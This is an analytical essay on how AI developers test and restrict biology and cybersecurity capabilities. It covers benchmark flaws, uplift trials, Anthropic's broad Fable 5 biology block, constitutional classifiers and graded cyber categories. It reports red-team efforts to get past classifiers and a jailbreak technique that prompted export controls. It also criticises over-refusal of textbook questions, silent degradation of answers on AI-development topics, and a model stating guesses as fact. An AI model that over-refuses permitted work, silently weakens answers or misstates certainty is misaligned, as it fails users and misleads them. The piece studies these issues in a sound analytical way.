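The rank of Reflection's own model, Beam, depended heavily on the test. Among the 13 models, Beam came first on HPCT, tied for third on VCT, and came eighth on a test of general molecular biology. It came eleventh on both tests in which models worked as agents, one on DNA design and the other on evading the screening of DNA orders.

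### Shortcuts and saturation

Multiple-choice questions can contain clues to their answers. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% by chance. Options such as "all of the above" are also usually correct. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes similar clues in the cyber questions, though from a sample of only 28.

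*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which three models saw the answer options but not the questions. All three chose correctly on the same 405 of the 1,273 biology questions, or 31.8%. If each had guessed independently, all three would have been right on about 20. A model that got those 405 right and guessed on the rest would score about 49%, compared with 25% for guessing on every question.

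Some of the 405 questions may still require knowledge of virology. *BenchMarker* (2026), a study of flaws in multiple-choice tests, points out that a model may work out the missing question from the options, which can take real knowledge. However many of the questions require such knowledge, shortcuts inflate scores, so a high WMDP score is even harder to interpret, but a low one is still informative.

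Guessing works much less well on the newer virology tests. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct one and no others. Even with four statements, there are 15 possible selections, so a random guess is right less than 7% of the time.

Saturation is harder to prevent through benchmark design. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that their results no longer show which is better. Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated by June 2025, and Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench, so a better model could not score higher. Models can still score higher on VCT and HPCT, but comparing them with human experts is becoming less useful as a warning. All 13 open models beat the expert reference on HPCT, and the best five scored within one percentage point of each other.

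### From scores to people

The more serious criticism is that a model's score reveals little about what a person could do with the model's help. Ho and Berg describe two obstacles that written tests barely measure: physical skill, which people learn by doing experiments, and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards in 2025, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger.

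*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes two studies with human participants, which had mixed results. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. The other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, found no significant effect of AI on completing several stages of the work. The results are compatible because the first study tested planning, not the ability to carry out the work. However, the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

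Reflection ran a trial in which 20 people without a science background had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used another open model, Kimi K3. Both models had scored about twice the expert reference on HPCT, yet 17 of the 20 participants scored zero on the planning task.

The trial's limits weaken its apparently strong evidence that high benchmark scores don't translate into uplift. Refusals may account for some of the zeros. The trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure uplift over using the internet alone, even though Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. One participant with Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. If a single success could cause a catastrophe, rare high scores matter more than the typical zero, and a trial with 20 people can't show how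 rare they are.

### Measuring the distance to harm

CSIS proposes starting from the harm instead of the model. It describes a "gate", the point at which a specific harmful outcome becomes feasible for a given actor, and a "ladder" of the skills, money, equipment and access that the actor needs to reach it. Most actors already have some of these, so a test should measure how much of the rest the model provides.

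Under this proposal, evaluators would report the outcome and actor they have in mind, what that actor already has, and which bottleneck the model eases. They would also report how much the model changes the speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise involved, which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders.

On this approach, whether a skill is hazardous depends on who is using it and what they lack. Help with a laboratory procedure might be decisive for a well-funded group that has a laboratory but no virologist, yet add nothing for a state programme with its own experts or a novice with no laboratory. CSIS therefore recommends safeguards that target the specific barrier AI is weakening. That could justify a narrow restriction, but only if evaluators have identified the right barrier. The Frontier Model Forum warns that experts can misidentify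 it, and that a model that fails a test of one barrier may still help in ways nobody tested.

The approach also needs a separate assessment for each combination of actor and outcome, and the Forum says realistic simulations take too many resources to run on every model. Simulations can also mislead, because a study that gives novices a working laboratory removes one of the main obstacles an attacker would face. Developers will probably keep using benchmarks for routine comparisons between models, and the Forum treats benchmarks as a first step that can show when a model needs closer study.

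### Where benchmarks and thresholds differ

Like the thresholds in lab frameworks, the CSIS proposal concerns what people could achieve with a model's help. WMDP, VCT and HPCT test a model alone, on knowledge relevant to parts of the process. WMDP leaves out most information about releasing pandemic pathogens because publishing it could be dangerous. Even a perfect score on WMDP may therefore not show whether a model can help with release, which both of Anthropic's thresholds include.

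Even a test with human participants can leave out the people a threshold covers. Reflection's participants had less technical training than the people covered by Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, so their failures are weak evidence about that group.

To assess the risk of novel weapons, Anthropic uses two automated tests of biological design. One is an RNA design challenge with results from 57 human participants for comparison. In the other, the model predicts properties of the shells of viruses used in gene therapy. Both skills are also useful for developing drugs, so a high score can show that a model is good at the research a novel weapon might require, but can't distinguish that from being good at medicine.

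The boundaries differ in cybersecurity too. Meta's framework includes large-scale fraud, which isn't among WMDP's cyber categories. WMDP puts the analysis of source code and of low-level machine instructions in the same hazardous stage. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 allow users to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often need to search. A benchmark that combined the two would be of little use for checking that rule.

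The conclusion drawn from a score can also depend on the baseline. Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", its term for a model that adds no material risk beyond comparable open models. Beam ranked first on HPCT with 61%, but four other models scored within a point of it, which is consistent with that rating. The same score would be much more worrying against a fixed baseline such as OpenAI's 2021 tools.

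Like OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic ends up relying on judgement. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 crosses its threshold for known weapons, and treats the model as if it does. It concludes that the model doesn't cross the threshold for novel weapons, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still restricted access to the model's dual-use research biology capabilities, as it had with Mythos 5.

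## The case for restricting a whole field first

In June 2026, Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty with an earlier model and restricted far more of biology. It released the model as Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations and as Fable 5 to everyone, with only the safeguards differing. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons. It still widened its safeguards, because it considered this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

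Until then, Anthropic's classifiers had blocked a narrow set of queries about biological weapons. In its launch post, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups doing very risky research, and models had become better at real scientific tasks. For example, the model did better than specialised protein models on the test of predicting properties of virus shells, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task.

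Anthropic responded by sending most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. It argues that misuse could be catastrophic, that attackers can make dangerous requests look like ordinary research, that training classifiers to make fine distinctions takes time, and that a broad block lets everyone else have the model sooner.

### What users ran into

The Verge tested the new model for an article titled *Claude Fable won't answer basic biology questions*. According to Silicon Canals, tests by The Verge and Business Insider found that the classifier sent the question "What are mitochondria" to Opus 4.8, along with questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and basic cancer mechanisms. None of these questions had a plausible connection to biosecurity.

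A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, found that the classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was firing on practically the first message of new sessions. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* suggests a possible reason: the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and stored memories, so they can flag text the user never typed. A disease modeller's files presumably contain a lot of text that could trigger them.

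Anthropic had expected complaints about its safeguards. The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) reproduces the notice that appeared after a question about mitochondria. In it, Anthropic warned users that the safeguards might flag normal content and explained, "These measures let us bring you Mythos-level capability in other areas sooner".

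The company also said its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers all of Fable 5's classifiers and all kinds of session, so it is little help in estimating how often biology sessions were flagged. If 2% of sessions were about biology and the biology classifier flagged every one of them, they would add only two percentage points to the total.

The biology restrictions drew mockery and irritation. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad, though he still thought Fable 5 was very obviously the best model. Fortune (2026) reported a bigger backlash against a different restriction. Fable 5 gave weaker answers to requests about advanced AI development without telling users, whereas Anthropic did tell them when it switched models for biology questions.

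### How bad the worst case is

Anthropic knew the block would frustrate legitimate biology users and accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It cited a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes, which a frontier model could speed up.

The argument relies on the idea that blocking a harmless request does far less damage than allowing a dangerous one can, which some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a broad block diverts 10 million harmless requests, and each diversion costs the user $1 in time or quality, or $10 million in total. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the block breaks even by reducing the probability of one by one in a million. A developer that overestimated this reduction a hundredfold would still be right to block if its estimate was at least one in ten thousand.

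With stakes this high, however, almost any restriction passes the test, including a block on all of medicine. A developer therefore has to ask how much each additional blocked topic reduces the risk. An attacker gains essentially nothing from a model's explanation of mitochondria, because biology textbooks already have one, so blocking it doesn't make anyone safer, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

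Some diversions also cost far more than $1. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 helped the company's protein designers do parts of drug design about ten times faster. If a block delays a useful drug, people could die who would have been saved, and those deaths must be weighed against the ones the block might prevent.

It is still uncertain how dangerous the model is. The best published evidence is about its successor, Mythos 5.1. In tests that Anthropic described in September, biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

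Another exercise gives more reason for concern. Five teams of biologists and AI specialists used the model to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had only general microbiologists, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from which. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

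The model also made scaling errors by factors of ten and presented guesses as if they were established figures. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch such mistakes, while others carried them forward. Together, these results give more reason to worry about skilled groups than about beginners, but they don't show that a catastrophe is likely. Anthropic also did most of the testing itself. MCNAIR reviewed the company's risk finding for Mythos 5.1 and called for new tests, larger studies with people and independent risk assessments.

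### Dangerous requests that look like research

According to Anthropic, sophisticated attackers know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. If a developer can't check who is asking, it can stop these requests only by also blocking the legitimate research they resemble.

Attackers can disguise their requests, which is a good reason to block dual-use research. It is a poor reason to block homework questions, because an attacker would still have to ask for something advanced to get a useful answer.

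The broader rule is harder to evade, because attackers can try to pass off their requests as whatever the developer exempts. Anthropic says making classifiers robust to such attempts requires further research and testing. A developer could reasonably hold off on exemptions until it had done that work.

### Whether the classifier needed more time

A classifier has to learn which content its developer considers in scope, and Anthropic says this takes time and repeated adjustment. Releasing a model early with a broad block can help, because the developer can see which harmless requests the block catches and write better rules. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, for example, it began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives.

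But Anthropic had already released a model of the same class, Mythos Preview, to a limited group in April. OpenAI's two-stage filter for GPT-5 had also shown that a developer could allow some biology and block the rest. It seems unlikely, then, that Anthropic needed weeks of live traffic to learn that questions about mitochondria are safe.

Finer distinctions are harder to make reliably. The second stage of OpenAI's filter missed about 16% of restricted help in a deliberately hard test, and Anthropic may have considered that rate unacceptable for a more capable model. Needing more time is therefore a plausible reason to block clinical questions that border on dual-use research, but it doesn't explain why the launch classifier caught textbook questions.

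### Getting the rest of the model out sooner

Anthropic says the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back until its safeguards had improved much further, which would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Most users had little to gain from waiting, because more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and in those Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The payments company Stripe reported that in early testing, Fable 5 took a day to make a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

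Compared with a delay, the block made hardly anyone worse off, which is probably the most persuasive part of the case. Biologists would have had to do without Fable 5 for biology either way, and under the block they could still use it for other work, as long as the classifier didn't flag their files.

The comparison is valid only if the alternative was a delay. If Anthropic could have had a somewhat narrower classifier ready by June, biologists lost access for no benefit. Outsiders can't check whether it could have, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in an early release. Once the model is out, most paying customers have what they want, so the developer is under less pressure to narrow the classifier for the rest.

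US export controls also interrupted the early release. The government had imposed them because of a technique for getting around the models' safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that both models had returned. Users therefore got less of a head start than Anthropic had planned.

### Textbook knowledge and the older model

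Critics objected that the block denied people harmless knowledge found in any textbook. Anthropic answered that it hoped to narrow the safeguards soon, and that a reply from Opus 4.8 was much better than a refusal. The second point is mostly right for a student, since Opus 4.8 can explain what mitochondria do. The student was delayed by a few seconds and perhaps annoyed.

The fallback worked less well for long or automated tasks. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, so one flagged message can affect hours of later work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Developers who build products on Fable models have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request gets no answer. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it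 blocks before the model has written anything, and says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks.

Independent testing became harder too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

The answer to the critics is weakest for professional researchers. A virologist with a hard problem needs the extra ability that Fable 5 has over Opus, which the fallback takes away. The block has also lasted much longer for these users.

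### The August revision

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the biology classifier, and checked that it still "generally" flagged harmful content and dual-use research. The company put the new classifier into use in early August, about two months after the launch.

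The change cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. It also let Fable 5 interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical work. Requests in subjects that were still restricted, such as virology, now went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

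The revision suggests that most of what the launch classifier blocked was not dual-use by Anthropic's own standards, but fell within the very wide safety margin the company had set. Anthropic produced a much finer rule within about two months, but this doesn't show that it could have done so before the launch.

The company published no rate of missed dangerous requests for either version, so it is unclear how much safety it gave up. Suppose the launch classifier missed 1 in every 100 dangerous requests. Whether the new one misses 1 or 10, fallbacks could have dropped by 85%, because dangerous requests are much too rare to affect the total. Critics who see the revision as proof that the broad block was unnecessary assume that the miss rate hardly changed.

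Anthropic could settle this by running both classifiers on the same set of dangerous requests and publishing the miss rate for each. OpenAI published a comparable figure for GPT-5, and an overall rate wouldn't show attackers which requests get through. Anthropic's assurance that the new classifier still generally works is some evidence, because a disaster would badly hurt the company, but "generally" could mean a miss rate of 1% or 10%.

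### What Fable 5.1 and 5.2 changed

Fable 5.1, released in September, kept the biology safeguards that Fable 5 had received in August. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the August update as cutting blocks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine by 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) listed the improvement among the September news, as 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Requests about life sciences research and development still went to Opus models.

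The new model did get a finer boundary in cybersecurity. Users could now ask it to find software flaws, though not to write attacks that exploit them. Anthropic expected this and other changes to reduce cyber interventions per session in Claude Code by about 60%.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents strong cyber and biology safeguards as the reason the company can offer the model to everyone. According to the help page for all three Fable models, the biology classifier was last updated on 6 August. The page describes the blocks as "intentionally broad" and lists drug design among the subjects that may trigger a fallback.

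Anthropic had therefore largely lifted the block on everyday questions after two months, but after five it was still blocking professional research, except by scientists admitted to its verification programme. When it revised the classifier in August, it said it would keep blocking professional biology and drug development requests because of their dual-use risk, so a need for more time no longer seems to be the main reason for the block. For researchers without verified access, the restriction now depends on the danger of misuse and the difficulty of telling attackers from scientists, and a better classifier won't remove either.

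## The case for restricting only specified threats

In May 2025, about a year before it released Fable 5, Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach. It introduced classifiers meant to block sustained help with biological weapons and leave the rest of biology alone. Someone who favours narrow definitions like this one can take the danger seriously and still argue that a short list of restricted tasks provides most of the protection, and that every addition needs its own justification.

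### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell reduce the tradeoff between misuse and legitimate use to two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. Since most use is legitimate, this ratio is low in most fields unless a single misuse can do enormous damage. The Targetedness Ratio measures how much more a restriction impairs misuse than legitimate use. It is the share of misuses the restriction catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake, adjusted for how much the restriction impairs each. The product of the two ratios is the harm prevented per dollar of legitimate value lost, so a restriction does more good than harm if the product is above 1.

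As an invented example, suppose that legitimate use of a model in some field is worth $1 million. A broad rule stops 95% of misuse and 90% of legitimate use, and a narrow rule stops 80% of misuse and 1% of legitimate use. The table shows the harm each rule prevents minus the value of the legitimate use it stops.

| Rule | If misuse would do $1 million of harm | If misuse would do $10 million of harm |
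|---|---|---|
| Broad | $50,000 | $8,600,000 |
| Narrow | $790,000 | $7,990,000 |

At the lower level of harm, the broad rule barely breaks even and the narrow one is clearly better. At the higher level, both rules easily pass the test, but the broad one is slightly better because stopping another 15% of misuse is worth more than the extra legitimate use it blocks. With these error rates, the broad rule overtakes the narrow one once misuse does about six times as much harm as legitimate use does good. If the narrow rule caught 94% of misuse instead of 80%, that threshold would rise to 89 times. The argument for narrow definitions therefore depends heavily on how little misuse a narrow rule misses.

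A restriction on a model's capabilities takes effect before anyone has done harm, when the developer knows little about what the user intends. For this reason, Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer later measures, such as removing harmful content or prosecuting the people responsible.

In their view, chemical weapons justify an earlier restriction, as long as it is well targeted, because the harm could be severe and later measures wouldn't be enough. For AI models that design drugs, they suggest a filter that blocks only compounds above some level of toxicity, with an approval process for researchers who need those compounds to develop countermeasures. Fraudulent emails are a harder case because they can look just like marketing, so a filter that caught them would also interfere with ordinary business.

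Severe harm can support either side of the dispute. Anderljung and Hazell point out in their paper that it justifies spending more on designing a precise restriction. But in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter version of the argument, they also accept that a fairly blunt restriction may be worth its drawbacks if the harm is bad enough. Under their test, a narrow rule is better only where somebody can write one that works.

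### Public knowledge and checkable rules

A definition based on uplift would leave out a lot of biology and chemistry, because an attacker gains little from a model that repeats what is already in a library. But a model could provide uplift using only public facts if it found hundreds of scattered ones, worked out which were correct and put them in order for a beginner who couldn't. A narrow rule may therefore have to restrict a combination of facts while permitting each one separately.

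Specific rules are also easier to check. If a rule covers a published list of chemicals and a classifier blocks a question about an unlisted chemical, the chemist who asked can show that the classifier made a mistake. Under a rule against "dual-use chemistry", the developer can always reply that it meant to block the question.

However, publishing a rule can also help people evade it. Anderljung and Hazell warn that if rules are too precise, people can stay just inside them and still do harm, and they note that tax authorities avoid publishing exactly how they detect fraud. Anthropic kept the details of the threats behind its 2025 safeguards private to avoid encouraging attempts, so outsiders could check the general categories but not the rules themselves. A developer can show the full rules to outside experts in confidence, which allows some scrutiny but doesn't help a user who wants to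 contest a refusal.

A short list of restricted threats also gives fewer people a reason to bypass the restrictions. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic expected limited interest in bypassing its classifiers because they blocked only a small number of applications and legitimate users could apply for an exemption. A classifier that blocks most of biology gives many honest biologists a reason to look for a workaround, which an attacker could then copy.

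### What the 2025 safeguards covered

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections with the model Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company hadn't determined that the model needed them, but couldn't rule it out. Keeping this kind of precaution narrow means that few users lose anything if the safeguards turn out to be unnecessary.

Anthropic said the protections applied only to "extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows" where the model's help would add to what people could do without language models. The company had in mind people with basic technical training. After consulting biosecurity specialists, it expected them to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

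| Question | In scope | Not in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons? | Biological weapons | Other CBRN weapons, at first; harms unrelated to CBRN |
| How much help? | Sustained guidance through a long process | Single facts that are commonly available |
| Compared with what? | Harm beyond what the tools of 2023 made possible | Harm those tools already made possible |
| Which ways around the safeguards? | Those that work on most questions in the field | Those that work on only a few |

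The model could still refuse questions that were "not in scope." Anthropic said the safeguards often blocked questions about single available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic's older protections, including refusal training, also remained in place.

Anthropic's safety policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. The company took this to mean that it should identify the most likely routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected a stricter reading that would have required it to guard against every route, because the drawbacks would be out of proportion to the benefits. It acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that required only a little help, and against approaches to weapons that it hadn't focused on.

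### From written rules to a filter

To apply this scope, Anthropic needed to turn a written taxonomy into software that could judge millions of conversations. A few months earlier, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) had described a way to do this.

The process starts with the constitution, and Sharma and colleagues published one for chemical weapons. It restricts conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and about evading certain controls. The list of permitted content is much longer. It includes about 40 kinds of harmless chemistry, such as cooking, batteries and wastewater treatment, as well as very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. It even includes crimes such as making counterfeit money, because the classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons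 content.

Next, a language model without refusal training writes thousands of requests across these categories, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removes any refusals. Software then translates and rephrases the examples and adds simulated attempts to disguise a request, so that the classifiers learn to recognise more than one way of asking.

Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this material and a large pool of harmless conversations. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through.

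Each classifier produces a score, so the developer must still decide what score triggers a block. Sharma and colleagues chose the settings that caught the most test attacks while keeping extra refusals below fixed limits. On one set of longer conversations, for example, the limit was half a percentage point. Choosing the threshold sets the safety margin, so it can undo much of the precision in the written rules.

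The production classifiers of May 2025 used a constitution with three categories: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be permissible but were relevant to the threats Anthropic had in mind. The third category contains the difficult cases, and Anthropic didn't publish where it drew the line within it.

### Refusals and computing costs

The prototype refused too much, about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It was also hard to defeat. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get it to answer ten dangerous questions, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

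Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers on chemical weapons alone. The new classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the system blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

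The good results come from different systems. The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attack was unusable, and that study ran only automated tests on the usable version. In a later public challenge with another early version, four people got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons, each after an estimated 33 hours or more of work. Anthropic warned that its production classifiers, which were smaller and tuned for fewer false positives, might be less robust than the versions in these trials.

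When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's constitution, which covered CBRN weapons in general, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, more than four times the increase in refusals from the classifiers for chemical weapons alone. The two constitutions may have differed in more than breadth, but the result suggests that a narrower taxonomy can greatly reduce unnecessary refusals even with the same training method.

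*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that needs much less computation. It judges each answer together with the request that prompted it. A simple formula called a linear probe first checks the numbers that the main model computes as it writes, which adds almost no computation. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the exchange to a second classifier, and the system combines both scores. The probe can be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse requests itself. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that began in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests.

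| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | Serious weaknesses that testers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on requests and answers | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries |
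| Production version, with the probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which overstates the new design's effect. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps different rules or thresholds. Two of their intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. The reduction in cost is much clearer. The new systems also seem more robust than the old one, although finding one weakness in one system and two in another is too little evidence to show which is better.

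These rates are averages over all Claude users, most of whom never ask about biology. If professional biologists made 1% of requests and received all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that one in 20 of their requests was refused. Anthropic's tests before the release of Opus 4 suggest that its "narrow" classifiers did block specialists' requests. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which excludes explicitly hazardous material, they blocked the question or the model's answer 72.3% of the time. They also blocked 64.6% of WMDP. Anthropic treated these results as evidence of good coverage, but they would also give a virologist reason to apply for an exemption.

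### Threats that the list doesn't anticipate

Critics of narrow definitions object that a list covers only the threats its writers already know about. An attacker may choose a different approach, or a weapon nobody had thought of when the list was written. The list also goes out of date as models improve, because a task that was harmless when one model did it badly can become dangerous when the next model does it well.

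The usual reply is that developers can revise the list. In one experiment, Anthropic produced a new classifier for newly discovered attacks in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluated it in one to two hours, though deployment could take days. Changing the taxonomy itself takes longer; the work on Fable 5's constitution took several weeks.

Speed helps only if the developer notices the problem. Anthropic planned to watch for new threats by monitoring traffic, consulting experts and paying outside firms to follow criminal forums. These methods are better suited to finding new ways around the safeguards than to finding a kind of weapon that isn't on the list, because monitoring software also needs a description of what to look for.

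Revisions can also make a narrow rule broader. In the same experiment, the classifier went from blocking 17.9% of harmless graduate-level biology questions to blocking 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably correct this by adding more examples of harmless advanced biology. Without such corrections, a developer that keeps patching a narrow classifier could unintentionally end up with a broad one.

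A developer can reassess uplift each time it has a stronger model. Anthropic, for example, committed to reviewing its safeguards at least once a year. It also promised to reconsider the threats and its classifiers' coverage before releasing any substantially different model, and to take corrective action within 30 days of learning of a significant change.

This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that the list will stay short. Anthropic measured harm against the tools of 2023, and with a fixed baseline, each improvement in the model tends to add tasks to the list.

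### Why Anthropic widened its scope

Anthropic's two reasons for widening the scope with Fable 5, better-resourced attackers and more capable models, each undermined an assumption behind the 2025 safeguards.

Those safeguards were designed to stop an attacker who needed help with a long series of steps. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why blocking some answers works well against such a person. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step with full help, and 50% with half the detail. They estimate that their most successful tester would get full help 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, for a 77% chance per step. Over ten steps, the classifiers would cut the chance of success from about 60% to 7%. A skilled team that needed the AI for only one step would still have a 77% chance of completing it, instead of 95%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real projects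 are messier, and people can recover from mistakes by asking again. But the model shows why safeguards designed to stop beginners might do much less to stop experts.

As models got better at science, it became harder to specify what to restrict. Anthropic worried that the skill Mythos 5 had shown with the shells of gene therapy viruses could also help someone design a dangerous virus. A rule about weapons wouldn't cover work on these shells, and restricting that work would also restrict gene therapy. The argument that dangerous help was freely available elsewhere had also weakened, because Anthropic concluded from its tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else.

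Anthropic reassessed uplift when a new model arrived, as defenders of narrow lists recommend, and concluded that it needed a wider restriction. Adding a few more threats to the old list wouldn't have covered weapons that nobody had designed yet, so the company changed the default. In 2025, a biology question generally got through unless it resembled something on the restricted list. With Fable 5, Anthropic started from a broad block and wrote exemptions, so a biologist whose work didn't fit one of them could expect an answer from a weaker model.

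## The case for graded categories and access by user

The safeguards of 2025 and the Fable 5 block differ greatly in breadth, but each has one main boundary, with the model's normal answer on one side and a refusal or a weaker model's answer on the other. Wherever a developer draws such a boundary, some legitimate users fall on the restricted side only because their work resembles an attack. For example, a hospital's security team testing its own network makes much the same requests as an intruder trying to break into it.

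The alternative is to divide hazardous skills into many categories and choose a response for each. A developer can allow full answers, limit answers to general terms, record answers for review, require users to prove who they are, or refuse everyone. This approach avoids having to settle whether a whole field should count as hazardous, because a broad category does little damage if the response to it is mild.

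### Anthropic's four cyber categories

In July 2026, when Fable 5 returned after its suspension, Anthropic published a list that sorts cyber requests by how much they help attackers compared with defenders. The list refers to exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws, and to penetration testing, which is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

| Category | Anthropic's reason | Examples | Intended response in Fable 5 |
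|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Attackers gain far more than defenders, or the potential harm is very high | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; malware development | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Professionals do this work daily, but it imitates an attack | Penetration testing; exploit development; finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
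| Low-risk dual use | The work helps defenders more than attackers | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can already find; testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | The work improves security, with little or no chance of abuse | Debugging; installing patches; analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

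These classifiers do not cover fraud, cheating at games or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, although Anthropic has separate ones for some such activities.

For an ordinary user in July, the four categories led to only two outcomes, an answer or a block. Anthropic blocked both a professional penetration tester and a ransomware gang, but for different reasons. It blocked the tester because it couldn't tell who was asking, so a reliable check on users would remove the need for that block. It would still block the gang after such a check, because ransomware is unacceptable whoever asks for it.

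The safety margin mostly affects low-risk requests, which Anthropic doesn't consider very concerning. If its classifiers became more accurate, Anthropic could restore the most access for defenders by allowing more of these requests, without changing its view of what is dangerous.

### Defence evasion and malware analysis

Defence evasion means getting past antivirus software and other protections without being noticed. Defenders do this too, for instance to find out what their own detection software misses. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders use evasion regularly, but puts it in the prohibited category because the potential for harm is high and real attackers use it often.

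By the reasoning in the rest of the list, evasion could just as well be classed as high-risk dual use, since authorisation separates the legitimate case from the harmful one. Anthropic has evidently made a judgement about severity that the category's name doesn't reflect. The company says it may add or remove items over time.

For some users, it may already have done so. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the access that security professionals can get once the company has checked them. Approved red teams, who attack an organisation with its permission, can use Claude to imitate real attackers and develop offensive tools. It's hard to see how they could do this realistically without any evasion. Anthropic also lists activities it prohibits for every user, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Evasion isn't on the list, though the list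 isn't exhaustive. "Prohibited" in July therefore seems to have meant prohibited for the general public.

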